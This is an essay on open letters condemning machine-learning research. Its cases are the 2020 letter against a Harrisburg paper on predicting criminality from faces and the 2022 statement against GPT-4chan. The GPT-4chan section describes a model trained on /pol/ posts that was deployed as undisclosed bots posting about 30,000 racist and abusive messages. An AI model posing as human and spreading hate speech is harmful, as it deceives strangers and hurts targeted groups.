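# Petitions and Open Letters Condemning Machine Learning Papers and Models

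## What a public condemnation of research is and how its effect can be judged

In June 2020 more than a thousand researchers and technologists signed an open letter against a paper in which researchers at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania said their software could tell from a photograph of a face whether a person would commit a crime. The publisher, Springer, responded that it would not print the paper, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020). In June 2022 hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement condemning Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, for deploying GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on a message board full of racist posts and then set to post there as if it were human. By then Hugging Face, which hosted the model for download, had disabled access to it, according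 to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022).

A public condemnation is a signed statement in which many people declare a named paper, model or research programme unacceptable, whether or not they demand that anyone act. The 2020 signers made demands of a publisher, while the 2022 signers declared that Kilcher deserved censure without asking anyone to act. Neither group had formal power over its target. Signers without such power can hope to have an effect through a professional norm, which is a shared expectation about what members of a profession may do, backed by approval and disapproval. They can also hope to persuade a gatekeeper, which is a body able to withhold something the work needs, such as a publisher, model host, employer, funder or regulator.

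A technical critique, which concerns whether a claim is true, is easy to confuse with a condemnation. Kilcher announced that GPT-4chan was more truthful than OpenAI's GPT-3 because it scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov replied that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test. The small gain therefore most likely meant that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, had made the answers more random. A reader can accept this critique without having an opinion on whether Kilcher should have released the model.

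A complaint to an editor goes to one person who has a duty to deal with it. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland has brought about many retractions by reporting faulty papers, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. People who join a boycott refuse to work for or buy from its target, as machine learning researchers did in 2018 when they pledged not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new subscription journal.

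A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper it has published, and it doesn't require public pressure. SPIE's *Journal of Electronic Imaging* planned to retract nearly 80 papers after the publisher itself discovered fake reviewer accounts and recycled reviewer reports. Springer rejected the Harrisburg paper before publication, so that was not a retraction.

A general policy appeal asks for a rule that would bind everyone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR (2023), a research institute, counted more than 2,000 signers. They used GPT-4 as a threshold and did not condemn any particular model. In practice, a general appeal can be hard to distinguish from a condemnation of particular work. The Coalition for Critical Technology, the group of scholars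 that drafted the 2020 letter, wanted to stop a whole line of research and regarded the Harrisburg paper as one instance of it.

### From paper or model to public use

Who can act on a condemnation depends on what stage the work has reached. Before any of it is public, an employer or funder can refuse to support it, and an ethics board may have to approve it if it involves human subjects.

Most machine learning papers appear as preprints, which authors post on a public archive before peer review. Most of the field uses one archive, where volunteer moderators can decline a submission, for example because it lacks originality or breaches scholarly standards, but do not peer review it. Posted papers stay on the record permanently. If an author withdraws a paper, they add a new version marked as withdrawn, and the older versions stay readable.

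Before publication, reviewers and editors at a conference or journal can reject a paper, and a publisher can decline to print the proceedings. After publication, the remedies are weaker and slower. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, recommends retracting papers that are seriously flawed or misleading, and issuing an "expression of concern" to warn readers when an inquiry will take months. An earlier version of its guidelines said that retraction is not usually appropriate when the main findings are still reliable and a correction could deal with the errors. It is therefore harder to get a paper retracted by arguing that a sound finding is dangerous than by showing that the finding is wrong.

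A developer can release a trained model without peer review by uploading it to a host such as Hugging Face, where visitors can download it. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, found that Hugging Face had no content policy suited to a case like GPT-4chan when Kilcher uploaded it, although its terms of service allowed the company to remove any content that concerned it. A year later, its staff listed their options for a high-risk model in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. They could make the model less visible on the site, ask its owner to gate it (limit it to people who request access or accept conditions), ask the owner to make it private, or disable access. None of these measures removes copies that people have already downloaded. People had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times before the company disabled access, and in KCramer's *Decision to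 Post*, a discussion on the model's page, one user posted links to a duplicate elsewhere.

When a company builds a system and sells it as a product, petitioners may have no outside publisher or host to appeal to. The company's executives decide how to respond, subject to any pressure from customers, staff and regulators. Frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models and mostly offer them through their own services, are usually in this position.

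### Five effects, and what would show them

A condemnation can succeed in one respect and fail in the others, so it helps to separate five possible effects.

1. *The gatekeeper withholds or removes the object.* The evidence to look for is a dated decision, made after the condemnation, ideally with a record that the people deciding had the condemnation in front of them. Removal from one place should not count as disappearance. When payment processors pressed Civitai, another model host, into banning models that imitate real people, its users moved over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

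2. *The gatekeeper changes its rules.* This calls for the old text, the new text and some sign of why they differ. It also calls for evidence of enforcement. Since 2023 Hugging Face has prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. In July 2026 Senator Margaret Wood Hassan demanded an explanation from the company, in a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026), after the watchdog AI Forensics examined nearly 500 image tools on the site and found signs that 3 percent of them moderated their output. A rule on paper had changed rather little.

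3. *The author changes conduct.* Later papers and releases are the test here. Promises are weak evidence: Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that its faculty were "updating the paper to address concerns raised", which leaves open whether they dropped the idea, softened it or sent it elsewhere.

4. *Others are deterred.* This may be the most important effect, and it is certainly the hardest to see, because a project that nobody starts leaves no trace. A fall in similar work would be suggestive if neighbouring topics showed no such fall. So would testimony from researchers who gave something up. Even then there is the possibility of substitution, in which others do the work that the deterred person or laboratory abandons, and the total stays where it was.

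5. *A norm is stated that later decisions rely on.* To show this, one needs an editor, host or legislator who cites the condemnation or plainly borrows from it. Resemblance is not enough. Gorwa and Veale describe a family of model licences, OpenRAIL, under which users lose their rights if they try to predict criminality. The drafters may have had the 2020 letter in mind, or may have reached the same view from the same long-running criticism of such work.

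### The counterfactual problem

Attributing any of these effects to a condemnation requires a claim about what would have happened without it. A paper or model may be taken down after a letter for reasons that predate the letter.

The 2020 case shows why the number of signatures on a letter doesn't measure its influence. Springer Nature said afterwards, in an update that MIT Technology Review added to its report, that the series editor decided on 16 June to reject the paper and told the authors on 22 June, the date on the open letter. If those dates are right, the letter cannot have caused the decision, however many people signed it. Biometric Update's *Scientists, sociologists speak out against biometrics research that allegedly predicts criminals* put the number at over 500, and Vice's *Over 1,000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* put it at over 1,000. Such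 counts measure how widely people shared an opinion by a certain day.

Springer's dates do not fully settle what effect the letter had, though. Springer issued them after the letter had embarrassed it, and it had an interest in presenting the rejection as ordinary peer review. Biometric Update also reported that the university's announcement of the paper in May had set off an outcry well before 16 June, so an editor could have felt pressure even without a letter. Springer responded to the letter by saying publicly what would happen to the paper, so the letter may have had that smaller effect, which is consistent with the dates.

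Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. Hugging Face published a new content policy in August 2022, two months after the GPT-4chan affair, and revised it heavily in June 2023. Gorwa and Veale connect the affair with the company's decision to write fuller rules, which seems plausible. But they also point out that by 2023 the site had grown and leading laboratories were using it to share large generative models, which would have called for better rules in any case. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) attributes the revision to the difficulty of moderating machine learning systems and the importance of consent, and does not mention GPT-4chan. Companies seldom say publicly that a scandal influenced them, so the omission proves little, but the case for influence still rests on timing and plausibility.

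A condemnation and a gatekeeper's decision may also both result from the same change in opinion. In the week of 8 June 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all announced that they were ending or partly suspending their face recognition products. The letter against the Harrisburg paper came two weeks later. Whatever influenced those companies could also have influenced an academic editor, and it surely added signatures to the letter.

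### Outcry and letter

Much of what people credit to an open letter happened earlier, during an informal outcry of posts, replies and direct messages that nobody signed as a group. In the case of GPT-4chan, critics objected on 3 June 2022, the day Kilcher's video appeared. On 7 June, the chief executive of Hugging Face announced that gating was live (post reproduced in Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). The company disabled access to the model soon afterwards, before the formal statement began to circulate on 21 June.

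Outcries are probably better at getting things taken down, and letters, if they have an advantage, are probably better at stating norms. An outcry is quick and can reach a gatekeeper while the decision is still open, sometimes with a workable proposal attached. In the discussion on the model's page, a doctor and safety researcher suggested the registration system that medical archives use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. Hugging Face has since built such discussions into the site. Under the procedure in its *Moderation*, a user who reports a model opens a public discussion of it. A letter takes longer to draft and sign (more than twenty scholars contributed to early versions of the 2020 one), but it has fixed wording and a list of names, so an editor or a committee can cite it years later.

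An outcry is also harder to describe fairly than a letter. Kurenkov found that users of Hugging Face and the forum Less Wrong were mostly critical of Kilcher, while those on Hacker News and Reddit's machine learning forum generally responded well to him. Anyone who looked at only one of these sites would get a false idea of what "the community" thought. A letter is also an incomplete record of opinion, because it leaves out people who read it and declined to sign.

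### What the kinds of evidence can bear

Documented cases can establish the order of events and sometimes a gatekeeper's stated reasons, but not what would have happened without the condemnation. They are also skewed toward cases that made the news. Comparing condemnations that worked with ones that failed partly addresses these problems. If letters succeed only when a publisher or host still controls the paper or model, that pattern would be stronger evidence than any single case, though the cases are few and differ in many ways.

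Counts of later papers and models can show whether a condemned line of work shrank. These counts depend heavily on the search terms, and they miss work that researchers abandoned or continued privately. A rising count does not rule out deterrence, because it might have risen faster without the condemnation.

Surveys can capture private decisions that counts miss, but they rely on self-reports, and researchers may not like to admit that they gave in to disapproval or that they ignored it. Experiments can assign disapproval at random, which allows a direct estimate of what people would have done without it, but the stakes are usually small because participants give up a hypothetical project rather than a career or a company. Theory and analogy with other professions can identify the conditions under which disapproval ought to restrain people, such as whether their peers can see what they do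 and whether anyone is ready to replace them. Only the other kinds of evidence can show whether those conditions hold in machine learning.

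## The 2020 letter against a paper on predicting criminality from faces

On 5 May 2020 Harrisburg University announced that two of its professors and a doctoral student had written software "capable of predicting whether someone is likely going to be a criminal". The student, Jonathan W. Korn, was a former New York police officer. His paper with Nathaniel J.S. Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian was called *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*. According to the press release, the software needed only a picture of a face and worked "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". The science humour magazine Improbable Research copied the text the next day in *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020), and wondered whether the researchers had tried the software on photographs of themselves.

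Ashby said the researchers hoped to produce tools for crime prevention, law enforcement and the military, and that the next step was "finding strategic partners", according to Biometric Update's *Biometric software that allegedly predicts criminals based on their face sparks industry controversy*. The university also said the work would appear in a Springer Nature book series on computational science. The researchers did not make the paper public, so outsiders could not check how many faces it used, where the photographs came from or how it defined a criminal.

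Some of the earliest objections came from companies that sell biometric products. Michael Petrov, a vice-president at the iris recognition company EyeLock, wrote on LinkedIn that he had never seen a study "more audaciously wrong and still thought provoking". He argued that people inherit their faces from ancestors who mostly committed no crimes, and he suspected that the model had merely memorised its training examples. Tovah LaDier, who ran the industry's trade association, compared the idea to astrology and eugenics. She also worried that it could "threaten facial recognition progress", which gave the industry a commercial reason to distance itself from the paper. Her members still wanted to read the paper to be sure they had understood it.

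Twitter users were ridiculing the announcement too. The university deleted its tweet and then the press release, as Vice's *University Deletes Press Release Promising ‘Bias-Free’ Criminal Detecting Algorithm* recounts, and the page was gone by about 7 May. Ashby told Vice that it would stay down until the researchers had time to write a version that would "address the concerns raised". This removal is easier to attribute to public disapproval than anything else that happened to the Harrisburg work, because it came within days and Ashby linked it to the criticism. It affected only the publicity, though, and the paper was still with the publisher.

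### The letter and its demands

Theodora Dryer, a researcher at New York University, posted about the paper on Twitter in May and called for an open letter. Others joined her in a shared document. Dryer edited the letter with five others: NM Amadeo; Chelsea Barabas and Beth Semel of MIT; Audrey Beard of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Sonja Solomun of McGill University. In Radical A.I.'s podcast interview *Resistance Against the Tech to Prison Pipeline*, Beard later estimated that each of them had worked about 20 hours a week for five weeks. They named themselves the Coalition for Critical Technology, addressed the letter to Springer and titled it "Abolish the #TechToPrisonPipeline". The letter is dated 22 June, and Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research* gives 23 June as the publication date.

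The organisers promoted the letter as a protest against "Physiognomy 2.0". Physiognomy is the practice of inferring character or conduct from the face or body, and scientists widely reject it as pseudoscience. The letter had between 500 and 1,000 signatures in early reports, 1,700 by the time the BBC published *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias*, and 2,435 when Beard and Solomun gave their interview. The signers included Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who were known for studying bias in face recognition.

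Vice's headline called the signers "AI experts", but only some of them were. Beard recalled that they included many sociologists, anthropologists, historians and legal scholars, along with technology workers, journalists and some prominent machine learning researchers. Reluctance to sign came largely from computer scientists. Some senior people refused because they thought the claims might be valid under certain circumstances. The letter therefore shows that a broad group of scholars objected, but it is weaker evidence of what researchers in the paper's own field thought.

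The signers made three demands:

1. Springer should drop the paper and explain publicly why.
2. Springer should condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and acknowledge its own part in encouraging such work.
3. All publishers should refrain from publishing similar studies.

Springer announced on Twitter on 23 June that it would not publish the paper, which met half of the first demand, but it never gave the explanation that the demand also called for. In a statement to VentureBeat two days later, the company said that the details of the review were confidential between the editor, the reviewers and the authors. It did not take up the other demands, and Solomun said in the interview that none of the three had been fully met. The missing explanation mattered because, if Springer had said that it rejected the paper because no one can infer criminality from a face,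 other editors could have cited that decision as a precedent instead of having only the letter to cite.

### The argument from biased records

The organisers made a case that did not depend on the paper's details. They had little choice, since the university and one of the authors refused to give a copy even to MIT Technology Review.

Training such a model requires photographs labelled "criminal" and "not criminal", and in practice the labels come from records of arrests or convictions. In a passage quoted by Vice, the signers wrote that these records depend not only on what offenders do but also on "who police choose to arrest, how judges choose to rule". They cited research showing that the American legal system treats people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations. A model that learns to reproduce the records will reproduce that difference too, and faces contain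 plenty of information about race.

Suppose that 10 percent of people in each of two groups commit crimes, and that the police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter of those in the other. Police records will then show 5 percent of the first group as criminals and 2.5 percent of the second. A model that predicted these records perfectly would label people in the first group as criminals twice as often, although both groups offend at the same rate. The claim of "no racial bias" was rash because testing a model on more records from the same police force would not reveal this error, since those records contain the same distortion.

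Beard went further, telling Vice that there was "simply no way" to build a crime predictor without racial bias. The organisers rejected the reply they expected from engineers, that better data would fix the problem. Beard blamed the criminal justice system and its ideas of what a criminal is, which cleaning a dataset would not change. Biometric Update quoted Solomun as calling criminality a social construct that nobody can measure, "visually or otherwise".

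The organisers' claim that no unbiased version could ever exist is not quite proved. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who had published a similar study four years earlier, replied to their own critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016). They conceded that it had been "a serious oversight" to treat court convictions as the truth, but argued that trained experts could make the labels more objective and that statisticians have methods for dealing with faulty ones. Labels could also, in principle, come from sources other than the police, such as confidential answers to questions about crimes people have committed. The organisers' claim is much stronger for systems trained on police and court records, which are the ones people were building.

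The argument is also consistent with the 80 percent figure, since a model could predict arrests fairly well by learning whom the police tend to arrest.

### How photographs from two sources produce a high score

Face recognition researchers Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) argued in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that the high accuracy reported in this line of work comes from differences between collections of photographs. A neural network will use any consistent difference between two sets of images. If every "criminal" picture comes from one source and every "non-criminal" picture from another, the network can separate them by the camera, lighting or file compression without learning anything about the people.

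Wu and Zhang, for example, used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, 730 of them labelled criminal, and their best model classified 89.51 percent correctly. Calling every man innocent would have been right 61 percent of the time. But the two groups of pictures came from different sources. Police authorities had published 330 of the criminals' photographs as wanted notices, and a city police department supplied the rest in confidence. Wu and Zhang collected the other 1,126 from the internet with an automated tool. They said that the criminals' pictures were ordinary government identity photographs, and that employers such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites. A man may well look different in a picture meant to attract clients than in one taken at a government office.

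Critics had already noticed white collars and hints of a smile in Wu and Zhang's pictures of non-criminals. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped the pictures to the face, which excluded the collars. They said their Chinese students and colleagues could not see any smiles, but did find the non-criminals somewhat more relaxed. They also admitted that they had been unable to control for social class, and guessed that accuracy would fall if they could.

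Wu and Zhang had assigned the labels at random and trained the models again, a check they thought their critics ignored. The retrained models could not tell the two groups apart, which is decent evidence that the original models had not simply memorised a small set of faces. It does not address Bowyer and colleagues' objection, however, because shuffling the labels also breaks the connection between a picture's label and its source. Wu and Zhang said they had separately guarded against differences in cameras and compression. Even if that worked, it would not remove a difference in how the men posed.

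Bowyer and colleagues showed that a simple technique can get a high score. They followed the design of a 2020 study that Hashemi and Hall later agreed to retract, using 1,721 police mugshots from an American government collection and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection. They described each picture by the directions of the edges in small patches, a technique much simpler than a neural network, and trained a classifier on 60 percent of the pictures. It classified 95.86 percent of the rest correctly.

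Then they gave the classifier 689 faces from a third collection, whose subjects they expected to have almost no convictions. It labelled 63 percent of them criminals. A classifier that had learned something about criminals should have flagged hardly anyone, but one that had learned to recognise a particular set of photographs could give any result on pictures from elsewhere. Bowyer and colleagues suggested that journals reject any paper in which the labels match the sources of the images perfectly, a rule an editor could apply without having any opinion on policing.

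Bowyer and colleagues also argued that the task makes no sense. Their example is a set of photographs of one man taken before he thinks of committing a crime, while he is planning it, after he has done it, in prison and after his release. Someone must decide which photographs to label as criminal. Labelling them all that way implies that some people are criminals from birth, and drawing the line anywhere else implies that a plan, an act or a verdict alters the face. This argument is persuasive against the idea that criminals have a distinctive look, but less so against someone who claims only a loose statistical association, as Wu and Zhang did when they denied having said anything about causes. Bowyer and colleagues themselves mention fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which can affect both facial features and behaviour, though they point out that the vast majority of criminals have no such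 condition. Their account of the misleading scores is more convincing than their claim that every attempt is "doomed to fail".

The two criticisms are independent. Matching the photographs would not answer the signers' objection to labels taken from police records, and a study with fair labels would still be worthless if its pictures came from two different places. It is unknown whether the Harrisburg paper had this second problem. Bowyer and colleagues had only the press release, so they inferred the problem from similar papers.

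### What 80 percent accuracy would mean for the police

Suppose that the 80 percent was real. The software would still have been of little use for picking out offenders, because most people are not offenders. Take 10,000 people of whom 1 percent, or 100, are offenders, and a test that is right 80 percent of the time for offenders and non-offenders alike. It flags 80 of the 100 offenders. It also wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 9,900 people, which makes 1,980. The police now have 2,060 suspects, of whom 80 are offenders:

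P(offender | flagged) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) ≈ 0.039

About 4 percent of the people flagged are offenders. At 95 percent accuracy the share rises to 16 percent, and it reaches half only at 99 percent. A program that declared everyone innocent would be right 99 percent of the time in this population, so an accuracy figure means little on its own. The Harrisburg press release did not give the error rate for each group, so nobody can do this calculation with the real numbers.

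Wu and Zhang did make this calculation with their own figures. Using a detection rate of 89 percent, a false alarm rate of 7 percent and a Chinese crime rate of 0.36 percent, they found that a man who tested positive had a 4.39 percent chance of being a criminal. They offered this to reassure critics who feared the power of the technology, but it also means that if police stopped the men who tested positive, about 96 percent of them would not be criminals. Wu and Zhang accepted this and said they strongly opposed any practical use of their methods, whereas the Harrisburg researchers were advertising practical uses for theirs.

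### Springer's dates and what the letter can take credit for

If Springer's dates are right, the series editor rejected the paper on 16 June, a week before the letter became widely known, and told the authors on 22 June. The letter can then hardly have caused the rejection. In its statement of 25 June, Springer also said that the authors had submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings it was going to publish, and that "at no time was this accepted".

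The May outcry came early enough to have influenced the rejection. Six weeks passed between the university's press release of 5 May and the rejection, and the release named the book series, so critics knew where to write. The release said that the paper would appear, but Springer says that it never accepted it. Perhaps the announcement was just premature. But Springer also referred to the editor's rejection of "the final paper", which suggests that there had been an earlier version, and the conference may have provisionally approved that one. If it did, the outcry is an obvious candidate for what changed between early May and mid-June, but if the paper was still waiting for review, there is no change to explain.

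Reviewers had enough reason to reject the paper without outside pressure. Bowyer and colleagues had submitted their critique, *The “Criminality From Face” Illusion*, by 4 June, before either the rejection or the letter, so specialists could see the flaws in this kind of work unprompted. (It appeared that December in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*.) But reviewers at another journal had approved a very similar study earlier in 2020, so rejection on technical grounds was not certain. The outcry may have contributed, but no editor or reviewer has said publicly that it influenced them.

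The letter made the rejection public. Journals and conferences normally reject papers in private, and the authors can then send the same manuscript elsewhere without mentioning the rejection. After 23 June, any editor who looked up the title would have found that Springer had rejected the paper and that a long list of scholars considered it pseudoscience. This would have made the paper considerably harder to publish, regardless of who decided what on 16 June.

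Beard said the letter also led at least one person who had done similar work to come forward and say that it had been a mistake, and that they had not understood why at the time. Beard did not name the person, and the podcast's hosts, who had signed the letter, were friendly and did not press for details. Still, a researcher changing their mind is more direct evidence that a norm is taking hold than another thousand signatures would be.

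The outcry over the press release came almost three weeks before George Floyd was killed on 25 May. If Beard's five weeks are accurate, drafting of the letter began around 18 May, also before his death. The protests that followed the killing therefore cannot explain why people objected to the paper, but they probably help explain why so many signed the letter and why Springer answered within a day. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had pulled back from face recognition only two weeks earlier. When Vice asked 45 other companies whether they would stop selling the technology to the police, most did not reply. The day after the letter appeared, Robert Williams, a Black man from Michigan, filed a complaint against the Detroit police, who had arrested him because face recognition software misidentified him. His lawyers called it the first known case of its kind in the United States.

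These companies sold software that identified people rather than predicting what they would do, but this difference hardly mattered to a publisher's press office in June 2020.

### Academic freedom

The university told the BBC that it supported academic freedom and that its staff's research "does not necessarily reflect the views and goals of this university". This was a tepid defence of the authors, and if Beard's recollection is right, few others defended them. The academic freedom objection deserves a better statement than it got at the time.

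Academic freedom is a weak objection to the demand that Springer drop this one paper. It protects a researcher's choice of what to study and say, but it does not oblige any particular publisher to print the result, and Springer's reviewers had rejected this paper anyway. The objection is stronger against the third demand, which asked every publisher to refuse similar studies in advance, whatever their methods. Wu and Zhang said that they had begun their study expecting to refute physiognomy. For readers who remained unconvinced, Bowyer and colleagues sketched experiments that would avoid the usual flaws, though they did not expect them to succeed. One would compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, and another would compare similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. A publisher who took the third demand literally would have to reject even a careful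 study that found no link between faces and criminality.

The second demand, to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, is also broad. Read literally, it covers the scores that some courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and a good deal of ordinary criminology. Some of the organisers would have welcomed that, but signers who were thinking only of faces may not have noticed.

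The organisers replied that publishing is not a neutral act. Solomun described a cycle in which a respected publisher makes a discredited idea look scientific, the idea creates demand for tools that promise to detect criminals, and the demand encourages more research. She said that academics can interrupt the cycle at publication, and that evaluating one another's work rigorously is part of their job. Barabas told MIT Technology Review that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it". Beard responded to the complaint that this brings politics into science by saying that scientists who insist they are not doing political work are helping to maintain the status quo. The organisers also said that they were not trying to punish three individuals, and they avoided naming the paper in the interview.

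This reply is convincing if the question is closed. Physics journals don't have to consider every proposal for a perpetual motion machine, and editors don't regard rejecting them as censorship. The signers believed that the question of inferring criminality from faces was also closed, since researchers in several disciplines had repeatedly debunked the idea. Anyone who agrees will see the third demand as asking publishers to enforce a standard they already have. For those who didn't sign because they thought the claims might sometimes be valid, the demand would have stopped the research that could settle the question.

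### What the authors did next

In June the university was still promising an updated paper. VentureBeat reported that a "new" press release had gone out with the same wording as the first, and that Ashby declined to say what had changed in the paper. The BBC and MIT Technology Review mention only that the release was removed, so VentureBeat may have seen a leftover copy.

No later version of the paper seems to have appeared under any title, although one could exist as a thesis chapter or an obscure preprint. In December 2020 a journal published Korn and Newman (2020), *A Deep Learning Model to Predict Congressional Roll Call Votes from Legislative Texts*. Its first author, Jonathan Wayne Korn of Harrisburg University, is almost certainly the Korn who worked on the criminality paper. He again used neural networks to sort items into two classes, this time predicting whether bills before Congress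 would pass or fail, and the model was right about 67 percent of the time.

The condemnation may have driven him to a safer subject. But doctoral students often have more than one project, and he could have started on the bills before anyone outside Harrisburg had heard of the face paper. Neither he nor his co-authors seem to have explained in public what became of the original paper.

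## The 2022 statement against GPT-4chan

The Harrisburg researchers kept their paper private, so their critics had to rely on a press release. Two years later, Yannic Kilcher published nearly everything about his model, *GPT-4chan*. He made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model that the group EleutherAI had released publicly, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous message site 4chan. The posts came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, a collection of about 134.5 million posts from 2016 to 2019 that academic researchers had put online to help others study the board. The training was routine; according to the documentation he uploaded with the model under the user name ykilcher, Kilcher went through the data once, following a public guide to fine-tuning GPT-J.

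A language model continues whatever text it receives in the style of its training data, and /pol/ users write a great deal of racist, antisemitic and misogynist abuse. Kilcher called the model "the most horrible model on the internet". He then had it post on /pol/ without telling anyone that it was a program, first through one bot and later through nine more. Mellor reported that the bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods. Kilcher estimated that they wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts on one of those days.

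Kilcher had disguised his connection so that the posts seemed to come from the Seychelles. Users started threads about "seychelles anon", and some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Users eventually spotted the bots because they posted blank messages. The model had learned to do this from people who post pictures without text, but the bots could not attach pictures. After Kilcher switched the bots off, users kept accusing one another of being bots.

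### Training, posting and release

Kilcher trained the model, let it post on 4chan and then released it publicly. A reasonable person could approve of one of these acts and object to another.

There is a good case for training such a model. People who want to detect hate speech need examples of it, and Kurenkov listed in The Gradient several earlier studies in which researchers had trained models to write some. Kilcher suggested that GPT-4chan could serve as a toxicity detector if its probability for a sentence were compared with that of the original GPT-J. A sentence that GPT-4chan rates as far more probable is likely to resemble what people write on /pol/. A researcher could make this comparison without showing the model's output to anyone.

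Posting a model's output affects people who never agreed to take part and can't be undone, and releasing the model lets strangers decide how to use it. None of the researchers on Kurenkov's list had released a model trained to generate hate speech. In his documentation, Kilcher strongly advised against using GPT-4chan in the real world without strict limits on scope, impact and duration. He had just used it on 4chan himself, but thought he had kept within such limits. He told Vice, in *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), that he had restricted the time and number of the posts.

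The first people to react disagreed about which act was worst. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, saw "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model" and testing it. Her main concern was that anyone could download it, though she also said no ethics board would have approved letting it post on 4chan. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the posting "pretty bad and inappropriate" but initially defended keeping the model available.

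### How Hugging Face came to block the model

Kilcher published his video on 3 June 2022. He also put the model on Hugging Face, opened a website where visitors could try it, and shared code for running it on a server, but he held back the code for the bots. He had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks earlier to discuss the release. The company was working on a gating feature, but it wasn't ready. Lewis Tunstall, an employee, said afterwards that Hugging Face should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

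Within hours of the video, Oakden-Rayner alerted Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face. Oakden-Rayner and others then objected on the model's page, in a discussion opened by Kathryn Cramer (KCramer), a graduate student at the University of Vermont. Delangue replied there, apparently on 6 June, that after much internal debate the company had decided to leave the model up, on the condition that the documentation and the video warned clearly about its problems and that visitors could not run it on the site. Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model about places like 4chan and about how to test for truthfulness.

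Several users pointed out a weakness in the second condition. Someone who wanted to flood a forum would download the model rather than type prompts into a web page one at a time. They argued that if a gate was nearly ready, the company should close access until it was finished. Engineers in Paris started on the gate the next morning, and Delangue announced on 7 June that a hurried version was live. He then told Vice, apparently the same day, that the company had blocked all downloads.

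Kilcher tried to reverse the block. In *Conditions for availability*, a discussion he opened on the same page as ykilcher, he said he would accept warnings, registration or any other terms, though he worried about a ban on all experiments with humans and disliked a definition of misuse that depended on other websites' rules. A staff member explained that the company had weighed open and reproducible research against the spread of content that hurts people, and had hoped to find a solution with him. When time for that ran out, the company gave more weight to the concern about harm. Staff later made the block indefinite because they could not find a licence or gate that would restrict the model to research.

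Oakden-Rayner, Hugging Face's best-known critic, had proposed registration for researchers. The company went further and concluded that no registration system would be good enough. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and posted copies elsewhere.

All this happened before the formal statement, except possibly the final decision, which is undated. But the day after that decision, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge published a commentary that discusses the criticism in detail and doesn't mention a statement by researchers, so the decision probably came first too.

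### What the signers condemned

On 21 June, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich published a short statement, "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". They admitted that AI researchers "currently lack community norms" for developing and deploying large language models responsibly, but held that researchers must still condemn clearly irresponsible practices, including Kilcher's deployment. They described /pol/ as a community linked to white supremacist violence such as the previous month's shooting in Buffalo, in which a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket. They also objected that the bots had posted deceptively, without identifying themselves as bots.

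Liang and Reich accepted that one could imagine a reasonable case for training a model on toxic text, for example to detect or understand toxicity. But they wrote that the decision to deploy this bot did not "meet any test of reasonableness" and that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure". They did not say who should censure him, and machine learning has no licensing body that could. They also asked nothing of Hugging Face, YouTube, Kilcher's employer or Kilcher himself.

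Liang and Reich also said almost nothing about the model's release, which had worried Oakden-Rayner most. Perhaps they thought that Hugging Face had dealt with it. Release would also have been harder to agree on. Meta had just let researchers download a language model the size of GPT-3, while OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own service, and people from both companies signed the statement. Some of them might not have signed if it had said which models nobody should release.

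Others soon overlooked the distinction that Liang and Reich had drawn. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reported that researchers were condemning the creation of the model, which the statement had explicitly permitted. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022), an essay by a University of Pittsburgh scholar, described the statement as censuring the model's release. If careful readers misremember what the statement condemned, it will be a poor guide for later decisions.

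The signers called the practice clearly irresponsible while also saying that their field had no norms. Their best defense against the charge of inconsistency is that Kilcher broke an older rule against tricking strangers into taking part in an experiment. People disapproved of this long before there were language models, and medical researchers have detailed rules about it. The missing norms concerned newer questions, such as who should be allowed to download a dangerous model, and the statement did not help with those.

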